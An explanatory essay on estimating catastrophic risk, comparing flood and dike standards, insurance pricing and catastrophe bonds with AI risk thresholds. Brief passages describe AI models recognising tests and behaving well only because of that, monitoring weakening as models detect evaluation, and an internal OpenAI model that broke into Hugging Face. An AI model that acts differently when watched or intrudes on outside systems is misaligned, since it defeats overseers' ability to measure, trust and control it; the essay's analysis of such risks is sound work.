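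The risk that remains when a safety argument might be wrong depends on what people would believe without it. A sceptic can object that both of the 1 percents are guesses, and that the same reasoning would make a new toaster look dangerous. But if the argument for a toaster failed, people could still rely on the safety record of millions of other toasters. For a dam, they could use the historical failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 a year. If an engineer estimates 1 in a million for a dam and has a 10 percent chance of being badly wrong, the total is still only about 1 in 90,000. Advanced AI has no such reassuring figure, because the absence of a catastrophe so far is consistent with a probability as high as 53 percent, and experts disagree widely.

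A second, independent argument for safety would greatly reduce the estimated probability. If each argument has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, both are wrong only 1 time in 10,000, and the total probability in the original example falls to about 2 in a million. But two arguments based on the same tests, or written by the same team, could share a mistake, and if they always failed together, the second would not reduce the estimate at all.

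### Attackers who adapt and models that notice tests

Unlike floods, hackers look for the weakest point in a defence. Suppose attackers can enter a company's network by two routes, which succeed 10 percent and 8 percent of the time, and the company cuts the 10 percent to 1 percent. If attackers chose a route at random, their average success rate would fall from 9 percent to 4.5 percent. If they always chose the better route, it would fall only from 10 percent to 8 percent. A risk model that assumes they choose at random would therefore overstate the benefit of the new defence.

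If AI makes an attack twice as likely to succeed, more criminals may also attempt it. A model that estimates the success rate and the number of attempts separately can therefore underestimate the risk. It can also overestimate the risk by ignoring how defenders respond. Murray's team held defences fixed, partly because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, and assumed that attackers could get past a developer's safeguards. Researchers can't determine from past data how these effects balance, because attackers and defenders will both have changed their behaviour.

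Test results may also mislead because models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute described in December 2026. If a model goes through 1,000 test runs without attempting sabotage, and behaves the same way in real use, the upper bound on sabotage is about 0.3 percent per run. But if it recognised 900 of the runs as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the bound rises to about 3 percent. The developer may not know which runs the model failed to recognise as tests, or whether there were any.

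### Whether AI can follow nuclear power

People who favour estimating AI risk point out that other industries also started with little data. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* concedes that early estimates of nuclear risk were poor, but argues that producing them forced experts to publish their methods, which critics and regulators then helped to improve. It also argues that refusing to give numbers only hides disagreement. Two people may dispute whether a safeguard is adequate because one expects it to fail and the other thinks a 5 percent chance of a million deaths is acceptable, but they can't discover that this is why they disagree until someone states a probability.

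This is a good argument for publishing estimates, but a weaker one for expecting them to become accurate. The 1975 American study of reactor accidents, which Jackson and colleagues call the first large-scale use of such methods on a complex engineered system, broke an unprecedented accident down into failures of ordinary parts. Pumps and valves fail often enough for their failures to be counted, and publishing a valve's failure rate doesn't change how it behaves. Whole reactors also build up a useful record over time. An industry with 400 similar reactors would need about 75 years without an accident to collect the 30,000 reactor-years that would show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year.

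Cybercrime comes closest to meeting these conditions. Attacks are frequent and victims report losses every year, so researchers can check their forecasts and correct them. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the 2026 figure to be $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. It will be easy to spot a risk model whose predictions are repeatedly too low, but a model that predicts ordinary losses well could still fail to predict a catastrophic attack.

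Researchers can test some steps of a biological attack but not the outcome. Righetti defines the main capability threshold partly by a controlled trial in which AI would have to enable an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make the virus. A safe version of this trial could replace one guess with a measurement. It couldn't show how many people would want to start an epidemic, which matters just as much because the model multiplies the two quantities.

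Estimates for loss of control over AI have the least evidence behind them. Nobody has counts of the component failures, the outcome has never happened, and the system may behave differently when people are measuring it. An estimate of 1 in a million a year would depend almost entirely on how sound the argument for it was, so reviewers would do better to look for flaws in the argument than to refine the number.

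## Setting standards when the hazard is changing

Most of the calculations so far treat the yearly chance of a disaster as fixed, but in practice it changes as seas rise, towns pave over fields that used to soak up rain, and AI developers release more capable models every few months. Engineers call this non-stationarity. It makes a limit like "1 in 100 a year" ambiguous, because the chance may meet the limit this year and exceed it in 2060.

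### One flood with several return periods

Suppose a river has a 1 percent chance of topping a levee this year, and the chance rises steadily to 2 percent over 50 years. The flood that tops the levee is a 100-year flood in the first year and a 50-year flood in the last. Its average yearly chance is 1.5 percent, which would make it a 67-year flood. The owner mostly wants to know the chance of at least one such flood in the 50 years, and for that each year needs its own probability:

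1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₅₀) ≈ 53%

If the chance had stayed at 1 percent, the answer would be 39 percent.

Estimates for real places shift by similar amounts. In *A safety factor approach to designing urban infrastructure for dynamic conditions*, Sharma, Lee and colleagues (2021) took the 100-year rainfall that past records imply for three American sites and recalculated its return period with a model that allows for change. Under that model, it is a 90-year event in Los Angeles, a 78-year event in Ellicott City, Maryland, and a 60-year event in Boulder, Colorado.

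The choice of past years also affects the estimate. *Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard* (2017) divides the record of sea levels at Delfzijl, on the Dutch coast, into overlapping 30-year blocks and estimates the 100-year water level from each. The results range from 412 to 490 centimetres. At Hook of Holland, a difference that large in water level would change its yearly probability about tenfold.

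### Whether stationarity is dead

In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) challenged the assumption behind all such estimates, that nature fluctuates "within an unchanging envelope of variability". They argued that climate change had made this assumption untenable as the default for planning water projects, on which the world was spending more than $500 billion a year.

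Slater, Anderson and colleagues (2021) report in *Nonstationary weather and water extremes* that the heaviest one-day and five-day rainfalls have increased at about two-thirds of weather stations worldwide, far more than chance would explain. Rivers also change for local reasons, such as new suburbs and reservoirs.

The critics mostly accept that the world changes, but they object to fitting a trend to a short record and extending it for decades. In *Stationarity is undead*, Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) re-examined three published examples, from rivers in North Carolina, New Jersey and the northern plains. They concluded that when analysts infer a trend from the data alone, the choice of trend adds a source of error, and the estimates may be no more accurate than those from a model with no trend.

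The river from the earlier example with a shape of zero, whose yearly peaks average 117 and typically vary by about 38, shows how this can happen. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to 30 years of peaks and extends it 50 years past the end of the record. The uncertainty in the slope alone gives the projection a standard error of about 52. An analyst who ignores a real trend is wrong by the amount the river has changed. Fitting the line therefore reduces the typical error only if the true trend is more than about 0.8 units a year. With 100 years of data, a trend of more than about 0.13 units a year is enough.

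On this river, a drift of about 0.4 units a year would turn the 100-year flood into a 50-year flood in 50 years, doubling the risk. The analyst should fit that trend with a century of data, but would do better to ignore it with only 30 years, even though it is real.

Apparent trends can also be temporary. Random swings can look like a trend over 30 years and disappear over 100. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* points to long records in which local trends are common but eventually reverse. Some apparent trends come from clerical errors. The *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026), from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, describes a station in Murfreesboro, North Carolina, where an observer recorded 11.10 inches of rain during Hurricane Floyd in 1999, but someone later typed 1.10 into the archive. One such mistake near the end of a short record could hide a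 real increase.

The Delfzijl result is open to the same doubt, because chance could explain much of the 78-centimetre difference between the estimates. The 90 percent interval around each estimate is between 146 and 285 centimetres wide. The study therefore averages several models, weighting each by how well it fits the data. It gives two of the models with a trend weights of roughly 20 to 30 percent each. The average tends to be closer to the more pessimistic estimate, as with the two flood curves discussed earlier.

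Milly and the critics disagree less than their titles suggest, since the assumption of stationarity can be false and still give better forecasts than a badly measured trend. Serinaldi and Kilsby, and also Slater and colleagues, would include a trend when it has a known physical cause whose future course is predictable. Rising sea level meets that test. According to *Rapid evidence assessment of non stationarity in sources of UK flooding*, average sea level is the one variable that British practice doesn't routinely treat as stationary.

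### Fixing the risk over a lifetime

One replacement for the return period is the expected waiting time, the average number of years until the first exceedance. The two are equal when the hazard is steady. For the levee in the first example, the waiting time depends on the yearly chance of exceedance after year 50, when the levee may no longer exist. It is about 60 years if that chance stays at 2 percent, 55 if it keeps rising at the same pace, and 84 if it drops back to 1 percent. The levee's risk over its 50 years is 53 percent in all three cases.

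In *Design Life Level*, Rootzén and Katz (2013) reject the expected waiting time until the first exceedance because it depends on what happens after a structure's working life ends. In their example, a dike has an expected waiting time of 251 years if a trend continues forever and 788 years if the trend stops when the dike's working life ends. They also consider the level that the sea is expected to exceed once, on average, over a chosen period. The chance of at least one exceedance in that period is always about 63 percent, which is far too high if an exceedance would be a catastrophe.

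The proposed design life level is the water level that has an acceptable chance of being exceeded at least once while the structure is in use. Designers choose both the years of use and the acceptable chance. For a hypothetical dike in use from 2015 to 2064, the level with a 5 percent chance of exceedance is 11.5 metres. A designer who assumed that the climate of 2015 would last would build to only 10.9 metres, and the actual chance of exceedance would be about 6.5 percent. For the same 5 percent chance from 2065 to 2114, the dike would have to be 12.6 metres high.

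A variant limits the risk in the worst single year instead of the total risk. The table applies these rules to the earlier river, assuming that the yearly chance of every large flood doubles over 50 years.

| Rule | Flood to design for, by today's odds | Flow | Chance of exceedance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in the first year | 100-year | 238 | 53% |
| Same 50-year risk as a constant 1% | 150-year | 250 | 39% |
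| No more than 1% in any year | 200-year | 259 | 31% |

Even the strictest rule raises the design flow by only 9 percent, because this river's large floods grow slowly as they become rarer. Allowing for drift would require a larger increase on a river whose floods have a heavy-tailed distribution.

The lifetime rule also has a weakness, because most of the risk can fall at the end of the period. Rootzén and Katz calculate a 10 percent chance that Fort Collins, Colorado, will have at least one winter between 2021 and 2100 in which the temperature stays above 24°F throughout. The annual chance was negligible in 2021 but rises to 2.1 percent by 2100. If the event were a deadly flood, people living there in 2100 would bear far more than their share of the risk.

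Dutch flood law applies its limit on the chance of failure to every year, so an owner can't offset a dangerous decade with a safe one. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection contrasts this with the European building code, which sets limits over 50 or 100 years and lets the yearly chance vary sharply within them.

### Allowances and safety margins

Many designers estimate the flood from past records and add an allowance for climate change, instead of fitting a probability distribution that changes over time. In England, for example, the Environment Agency publishes the percentages that developers must add to peak river flows, which vary by river and future period.

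Van Dantzig expected Dutch sea dikes to sink by 0.7 metres a century relative to the sea, or 35 centimetres in 50 years. If each metre of height divides the flood probability by e³, as in the earlier example, a dike's annual flood probability will rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,500 over that time. Builders can allow for this by making the dike 35 centimetres higher at the start, so that it still meets its standard after 50 years.

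An allowance is harder to set when forecasts disagree about the direction of change. *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* (Raillard, Poppeschi and colleagues, 2026) estimates future waves for offshore wind farms along the French coast. If the climate were stable, a farm designed for a wave height with a 1 percent chance of being exceeded each year would have a 74 percent chance of getting through 30 years without a higher wave. The paper looks for the design height that would keep that chance at 74 percent as the climate changes. For one site in the English Channel, four of the eight climate models used showed no long-term change in extreme waves, and three showed an increase under at least one emissions scenario. The eighth showed an increase with low emissions and a decrease with high emissions.

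A larger safety margin can cover this kind of disagreement. Sharma and colleagues found that for a storm drain to meet a 100-year standard under every combination of rainfall forecast, paving and working life they considered, its pipe had to be 1.4 to 1.7 times as wide as the usual guidance requires. It would then carry roughly 2.5 to 4 times as much water, because a wider pipe has a larger cross-section and less friction. That margin is very large, given that the rainfall's return period had changed from 100 years to between 60 and 90. Most of it covers the chance that the worst forecasts are right, and a town has to decide whether that protection is worth the considerable extra cost.

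### The new American rainfall atlas

Engineers can also update the official figures more often. American engineers size drains and culverts with NOAA Atlas 14, which gives the depth of rain for each return period. It assumes a steady climate, and some of its figures are old, such as those for Ohio, which date from 2004.

NOAA is developing a replacement, Atlas 15, which will cover the whole country, include events as rare as 1 in 1,000 years, and for the first time allow for trends. The first volume will estimate present risk, accounting for changes already visible in the records. The second will multiply those estimates by factors from climate models to project rainfall up to 2100. If the first volume gives a 100-year storm of 150 millimetres and the factor for 2070 is 1.1, a drain built to last until 2070 should handle 165 millimetres.

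The Daily Herald reported that work on the second volume stopped for months in 2025 after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered a review. A presentation by Smith (2025) of NOAA indicated that the full release would have only one volume. But in August 2025, *After Brief Delay, NOAA's Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead*, from the association of American floodplain managers (ASFPM), reported that NOAA had confirmed both volumes. NOAA had planned to release preliminary figures for the lower 48 states at the beginning of 2026, but in May 2026 it expected to release them by September, which left little of the year for a 60-day public review and the final version.

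Congress funded Atlas 15 only once, so nobody has guaranteed the next update. Because Atlas 15 allows for trends, it will go out of date more slowly than Atlas 14, but its projections will still need checking against new storms.

### The Dutch alert value

The Dutch use an alert value so that they can plan and build reinforcements while a dike is still within its legal limit. For each dike segment, the law sets a lower threshold, which is the highest flood probability it permits, and an alert value, which is stricter, so a weakening segment reaches it first. When a periodic assessment finds that a segment has passed its alert value, the water authority must inform the minister, and the segment meets one of the conditions for a national subsidy.

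Suppose the alert value is 1 in 3,000 a year and the lower threshold is 1 in 1,000. At the rate of sinking in the last example, the probability takes about 52 years to triple from the first value to the second, which is ample time for a project that may need 20 years. An ageing dike or a faster-rising sea would shorten that time.

The method works because the danger grows slowly compared with the time it takes to build. But the legal limit stays fixed between reviews, even as the property behind the dike grows. *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* (den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok, 2025) proposes a simple formula for adjusting the target when a project's date or design changes. For example, if the property grows by 2 percent a year and the reinforcement is 20 years late, the best target tightens from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 15,000.

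### Insurers reprice every year

An insurer has less need to forecast 50 years ahead, because most property policies last one year. Suppose a house's yearly chance of flooding rises from 1 to 2 percent over 50 years, and a flood there would cost the insurer $200,000. Expected claims rise from $2,000 to $4,000 a year, and the insurer can cover the increase by raising the annual premium by about $41 each year. It only has to estimate the next year's probability, and it can stop selling the policy if the risk becomes too high. The homeowner, like the owner of a dike, is exposed to the rising risk for all 50 years.

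Even next year's probability is hard to estimate. After the destructive hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, catastrophe modelling firms began offering "near-term" hurricane rates, which estimated activity over the next five years instead of the long-run average. In 2006 RMS, now part of Moody's, raised its estimates of expected losses in Florida, the Gulf Coast and the Southeast by about 40 percent. The change had a physical basis, because the Atlantic was unusually warm and warm water feeds hurricanes.

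No major hurricane (Category 3 or above) then hit the continental United States until Harvey in August 2017. Weaker storms such as Ike and Sandy still caused enormous damage, but the increase in major landfalls that the new rates implied didn't happen in the five years they covered.

Five years without a major hurricane hitting the country is only weak evidence that the near-term rates were wrong. Major hurricanes had hit about six times a decade, and at that rate a five-year gap has about a 5 percent chance. At a rate 40 percent higher, the chance is about 1.5 percent, so the gap favours the long-run rate by only about three to one. But it does show that knowing a cause isn't always enough to predict the rate. Warm water can produce more hurricanes, but how many reach land depends on winds that nobody can forecast years ahead.

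### How fast AI risk could change

AI capabilities are changing far faster than rivers. METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which amounts to a roughly tenfold increase each year. A time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

That measures capability, not risk. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe started at 1 in 10,000 and also grew tenfold each year, it would reach 100 percent in the fifth year. This result is absurd, so the growth rate of capability can't simply be applied to risk. A model that can work alone for ten times as long might be ten times as dangerous, hardly more dangerous if it is well guarded, or a thousand times as dangerous if the longer task is the only thing an attacker still lacked.

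We have good reason, by the critics' test, to expect AI capabilities to keep growing, because we know the causes. Developers keep adding computing power and improving their methods. We understand less well how those causes affect the chance of a catastrophe.

Even so, slower growth would make a yearly limit misleading. Suppose, only as an illustration, that the yearly chance starts at 1 in 10,000 and doubles each year.

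| Year | Chance that year | Total chance so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.08% | 0.15% |
| 7 | 0.64% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 9.9% |

If the chance had stayed at 1 in 10,000, the ten-year total would be 0.1 percent. With the rising chance, about half the total comes from the last year and less than a thirtieth from the first five. A regulator who measured the risk in the first year and kept relying on that figure would miss almost all of the total, and five years without a catastrophe would not be reassuring.

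Defences may improve as well. Developers can monitor their models more closely, software companies can use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do, and governments can screen orders for dangerous DNA. If more capable models double the risk each year and better safeguards then cut it by 40 percent, the risk grows by only 20 percent a year, and the ten-year total is 0.26 percent. If the safeguards cut it by half, the risk doesn't grow. The total depends on how fast new capabilities raise the risk and how fast safeguards reduce it, and nobody has measured either rate. Monitoring could also get worse, since models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

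### Per release, per quarter or over a whole transition

Developers already make most safety decisions when they release a model, so a limit per release would be easy to apply. But like any limit per model, it doesn't cap the total risk. If each model may carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever causing a catastrophe, four releases a year add up to about 0.4 percent over a decade, and monthly releases to about 1.2 percent. A limit per release also misses models that a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

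A quarterly limit would cover everything a company is running at the time. A yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 40,000 a quarter. If the risk doubles each year, it grows by about 19 percent between quarterly checks and by 100 percent between yearly ones. Anthropic already publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, so the schedule is realistic, even if the estimates are not yet good enough.

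The third choice is a limit for the whole transition to very advanced AI, however long that takes. This is the closest to a design life level, and it counts every model and every year. It would also show whether a slower, safer path carries less total risk than a fast one. The risk in the table would reach a 1 percent limit in the seventh year. But nobody knows when the transition will end, and the expected waiting time has the same problem. A company could also take most of the allowed risk now and promise to be careful later.

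A yearly limit of 0.1 percent would force action sooner, in the fifth year, when the yearly chance reaches 0.16 percent. It seems best to set both a total limit for the transition, so that many small risks can't add up unnoticed, and a limit for each quarter, so that nobody can put off all the precautions. The Dutch rule for floods prevents the same kind of delay by applying to every year.

The period a risk estimate covers should also depend on how long the decision lasts. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, much as an insurer can decline to renew a policy. If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and it can't withdraw the model when attackers find a new use for it. Publishing the weights is more like building a dike, so the company should estimate the risk over all the years people might use the model.

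### Alert values for AI

An early-warning threshold for AI would work like a Dutch alert value if it left enough time to prepare safeguards before the danger reached the limit. The necessary gap depends on how fast the risk grows:

limit ÷ alert value = 2^(time needed ÷ doubling time)

The time needed includes both the wait until the next test and the work itself. For the sinking dike, the risk doubles about every 33 years. The last row of the table shows what would happen if AI risk grew as fast as METR's time horizons, but that growth rate is only a supposition.

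| Risk doubles every | Gap for 6 months' notice | Gap for 2 years' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 33 years | 1.01 times | 1.04 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 102 times |

A threefold gap that gives a Dutch water authority half a century would give an AI developer less than six months in the case shown in the last row of the table.

Anthropic's early policy had a buffer of this kind, a sixfold gap in the effective scale of its models. If effective scale grows ninefold a year, as in the earlier example, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If AI doubles the pace of progress, the buffer lasts about five months. Google would likewise need to know how quickly its models move from its Tracked Capability Levels to the critical ones to tell how much warning the tracked levels give.

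A dike weakens gradually, but a new AI model can be much more capable than the last. If one release passes both the warning level and the limit, the warning comes too late. The gap between the two levels therefore has to be larger than the biggest likely jump in capability between tests. Developers can reduce that jump by testing during training instead of only at the end.

An alert is useful only if people know how to respond to it. Dutch engineers know how to raise a dike, and Dutch law sets out who must act and how they can fund the work. But when OpenAI published the threshold that Astra met a year later, it had not specified its Critical safeguards. A developer could avoid this gap by designing and testing the next level of safeguards as soon as a model reaches the warning level, and by agreeing in advance to stop if those safeguards aren't ready in time.

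## How insurers treat AI risk

AI developers rarely state a yearly probability of catastrophe, but an insurer needs one, at least implicitly, to set a price. If it charges $1 million a year for $50 million of cover and doesn't expect to lose money, it must put the chance of a full payout below 1 in 50 a year. Anyone who knew the premium and the cover could work out this limit, and the insurer would lose money if its estimate were too low. Insurance could therefore supply the number that AI frameworks lack, but at present it doesn't, because insurers mostly exclude the largest AI losses or cap what they will pay for them.

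### What makes a risk insurable

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies six criteria for an insurable risk, condensed from a list that Berliner published in 1982. The table gives the paper's judgments on losses from hallucinations, in which a model states something false, and from the failure of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which thousands of companies build their own products.

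| Criterion | Hallucination | Foundation model failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance: the loss is accidental | Met | Met |
| Measurability: insurers can estimate its probability and cost | Met | Partly met |
| Independence: customers don't all claim at once | Met | Not met |
| Bounded loss: the worst case has a limit | Met | Not met |
| Affordability: customers will pay a premium that covers the risk | Met | Not met |
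| Incentives: the customer doesn't cause the loss on purpose or through carelessness | Met | Met |

Cover also becomes unaffordable when claims are not independent. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million claim. Expected claims are $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, even a 1-in-200 year brings only about 19 claims, or $19 million. If they all come from the failure of one model, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

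The EU requires insurers to hold enough capital to cover a 1-in-200 loss. If the insurer does this and its investors want a 6 percent annual return on that capital, each customer has to pay about $11,000 a year in the first case and $70,000 in the second, before expenses. Few companies would pay $70,000 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000.

The risk from hallucinations may be greater than it appears. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) finds that reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew much faster, so incidents per use fell by about 80 percent. But the worst cases became more serious. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths. An insurer that based its premiums for hallucinations on the early claims would have charged too little.

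The criteria for insurability are harder to meet when the customer is an AI developer. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so an insurer can't spread the risk across many customers. A developer also controls how carefully it tests and guards its models, and it may take less care once someone else pays for accidents, a problem insurers call moral hazard.

### Exclusions and dedicated cover

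Most AI losses would now fall on policies that don't mention AI, such as those for cyberattacks, professional mistakes and general liability. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Trout and colleagues report that it accounted for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Insurers haven't priced that exposure separately, so the premiums contain almost no information about AI risk. Swift (2026), in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class*, reports that a few large losses will probably fall on existing products before AI becomes a separate class of insurance.

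Many insurers are now removing cover for AI risks from these policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Several large insurers have written their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of the exclusion forms.

There is a small market for dedicated AI cover, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest businesses will need 10 to 100 times that much, but think limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate. Trout has an interest in this forecast, as an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells such cover.

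Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the positions that public materials took on these threats, 53 percent were claims of cover, 20 percent were exclusions, and the rest were unclear. They relied largely on marketing materials, so the share of losses that insurers would pay is probably lower.

What insurers cover is also a poor guide to which AI risks are most likely. A companion study matched the threats to 3,054 public incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual decline in a model's accuracy as the world changes, although the study found no incidents of it. Drift may be more common than this suggests, since a company's model can lose accuracy without anyone reporting it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

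### One model, thousands of claims

None of the products that Leung and colleagues examined covers the combined losses that one failed model could cause across many insurers. Reinsurers worry most about this kind of event, which, unlike a hurricane, may not be confined to one region. Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply more than 80 percent of the foundation models that businesses use. In *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Bolivar reports the reinsurance broker's warning that a flaw in one of these models could cause losses across industries and countries at the same time.

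Kevin Kalinich of Aon, another broker, has said that insurers could absorb a very large loss from one customer but can't easily price a provider's mistake that affects many customers. *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (Visavadia, 2026) reports that Aon repeated the concern in November. An outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 gives some evidence of the possible scale. It cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion, according to *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026).

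Failures may not spread that completely. Most companies that build AI applications keep a backup model from another provider, and developers often fix flaws quickly. But insurers can't tell how much this helps. Gallagher Re complains that standard AI tests measure what a model can do, whereas an insurer needs to know how it fails and whether many copies would fail together.

### AI scenarios without return periods

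Insurers have begun to describe AI catastrophes in more detail. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, sort them into six families for the modelling firm CyberCube:

- legal claims over a model's design or training data
- false or harmful output
- bad automated decisions
- physical accidents
- attacks that exploit AI
- failures in the AI supply chain

They illustrate each family with real incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, but don't give any of them a return period, a probability or a modelled loss.

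Verisk estimates a 1-in-250-year loss of $606 billion from natural catastrophes worldwide. Trout and colleagues want modelling firms to estimate 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year losses for AI too, but in July 2026 they were still asking the firms to start.

The US Treasury already runs a similar exercise for terrorism. Each year it describes an attack in detail and requires insurers to estimate what they would pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose doing the same for AI catastrophes. The terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and insurers already have the staff to make the estimates. Rees (2026) reports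 that the Bank of England is considering a related idea, stress testing AI's effect on the financial sector.

These exercises would show how much an AI catastrophe could cost and which insurers it would ruin. But like the Lloyd's disaster scenarios, they wouldn't estimate how likely it is. An insurer can conclude that it would lose $3 billion without deciding whether to expect that loss once in 50 years or once in 5,000. It would need that probability to place the loss on an exceedance curve.

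### Nuclear, terrorism and cyber cover

Insurers have covered new and poorly understood dangers before. American insurers formed pools to cover nuclear reactors under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, when no commercial reactor had melted down. Today, traditional insurers would pay roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident. All reactor owners would share about the next $13 billion, whichever owner was at fault, and the government would pay the rest.

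The clearest safety improvements came after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when operators realized that they had large uninsured losses of their own. They created an institute to inspect plants and share incident data, backed by a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Safer plants paid lower premiums, and serious incidents fell sharply. Stricter regulation and the shock of the accident also deserve some of the credit. The mutual had an advantage that an AI version might lack, because it insured its members' own plants, which they had an obvious reason to protect.

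Trout and colleagues say nuclear insurers were pricing accidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, despite very little data. That is encouraging, but there have been few serious accidents to check the prices against. Nuclear insurers could also send engineers to inspect pumps and valves whose failure rates were known.

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers covered terrorism without charging for it. Afterward, they rushed to exclude it. Many loans required owners to have terrorism cover, so when nobody would sell it, airliners were grounded and large construction projects stopped. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought insurers back by committing the government to pay most of their losses above a deductible. After a smaller attack, the Treasury must recover much or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial policyholders' premiums. Taxpayers bear more of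 the cost of a larger attack, up to a limit on total payouts of $100 billion a year, and victims bear any losses above that limit.

The program made cover available again, but there is little sign that it made attacks less likely. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has increased moral hazard. Better security at one building can also lead an attacker to target another.

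Cyber insurance began with the same silent cover that AI has now, under policies that neither explicitly included nor excluded the risk. Courts spent years deciding what the old wording meant. Insurers eventually excluded many of the worst events, such as warlike attacks and the collapse of critical infrastructure, so the victims of a cyber catastrophe would bear most of the extreme losses themselves.

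Cyber insurance has had a mixed effect on safety. Some insurers check customers' defences or offer help after an attack. But they have often relied on yearly questionnaires, which customers can answer wrongly. There is also evidence that investigators' findings stay hidden after a breach because they could help someone sue the customer, which makes it harder for other companies to learn from the attack.

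When attackers are involved, AI risk is more like cyber and terrorism risk than nuclear risk, and insurers left the worst cyber and terrorism losses to others. The nuclear precedent is more relevant to accidents at an AI developer, where inspectors could check how the developer contains and monitors its models.

### Compulsory cover and an AI mutual

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed private auditors. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes giving that job to insurers through compulsory liability cover. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, whereas an insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay the claims. The insurer would base the premium on a model's computing power, test results and uses, and reassess the developer after a major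 change such as a new training run.

Weil accepts that extreme catastrophes would hardly affect premiums, because an insurer with $10 billion would go bankrupt and lose the same $10 billion whether the damage was $20 billion or $20 trillion. Compulsory insurance would therefore put a price on the more likely harms and leave extreme catastrophes to other measures.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, instead proposes requiring AI developers to carry insurance specifically for catastrophes. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid failures that annoy their customers, so insurance adds most when the people harmed aren't customers. The requirement would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and would prevent them from insuring themselves through subsidiaries.

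A mutual insurer with five AI developers as members wouldn't spread the risk very far, and one large catastrophe could bankrupt it. Its main value would be to give each developer a financial reason to inspect the others. That could work well, as it did for nuclear operators, if fierce competitors were willing to show one another their safety problems.

### What a catastrophe bond would reveal

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) explains how one for AI would work:

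1. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets.
2. The developer pays them a yearly return, called a coupon.
3. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, some or all of the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it.
4. If it doesn't happen before the bond ends, they get their money back.

Developers that score better on an independent index of safety practices would pay a lower coupon. The proposal assumes that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year and would want an extra return of four to six times that loss, or 8 to 12 percent. The coupon would cover both, so it would be 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover.

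The proposal also claims that the market would reveal something about the risk. If the bonds didn't sell at plausible prices, the danger might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. In the worked figures, though, the 2 percent is an assumption that determines the price. To go the other way, from price to probability, someone has to know how much extra return investors want:

expected loss = coupon ÷ (1 + risk multiple)

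Past catastrophe bonds have had risk multiples of roughly 2 to 5, so a 12 percent coupon could mean an expected loss of 4 percent or of 2 percent. That twofold range is much narrower than the range of expert forecasts, but the multiple for an unfamiliar risk could be well outside the historical range. Investors would probably want a higher coupon on AI bonds because a catastrophe would hit technology shares at the same time. If they refused to buy, they might think that AI was dangerous, or they might just dislike a complicated product whose seller knows far more than they do.

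Prices would be more informative when compared with one another. If one developer's coupon rose from 12 to 18 percent while investors' appetite for risk stayed the same, investors' estimate of its expected loss would have risen by half. If two developers issued identical bonds with different coupons, the public could also see which one investors considered riskier, which it can't do now.

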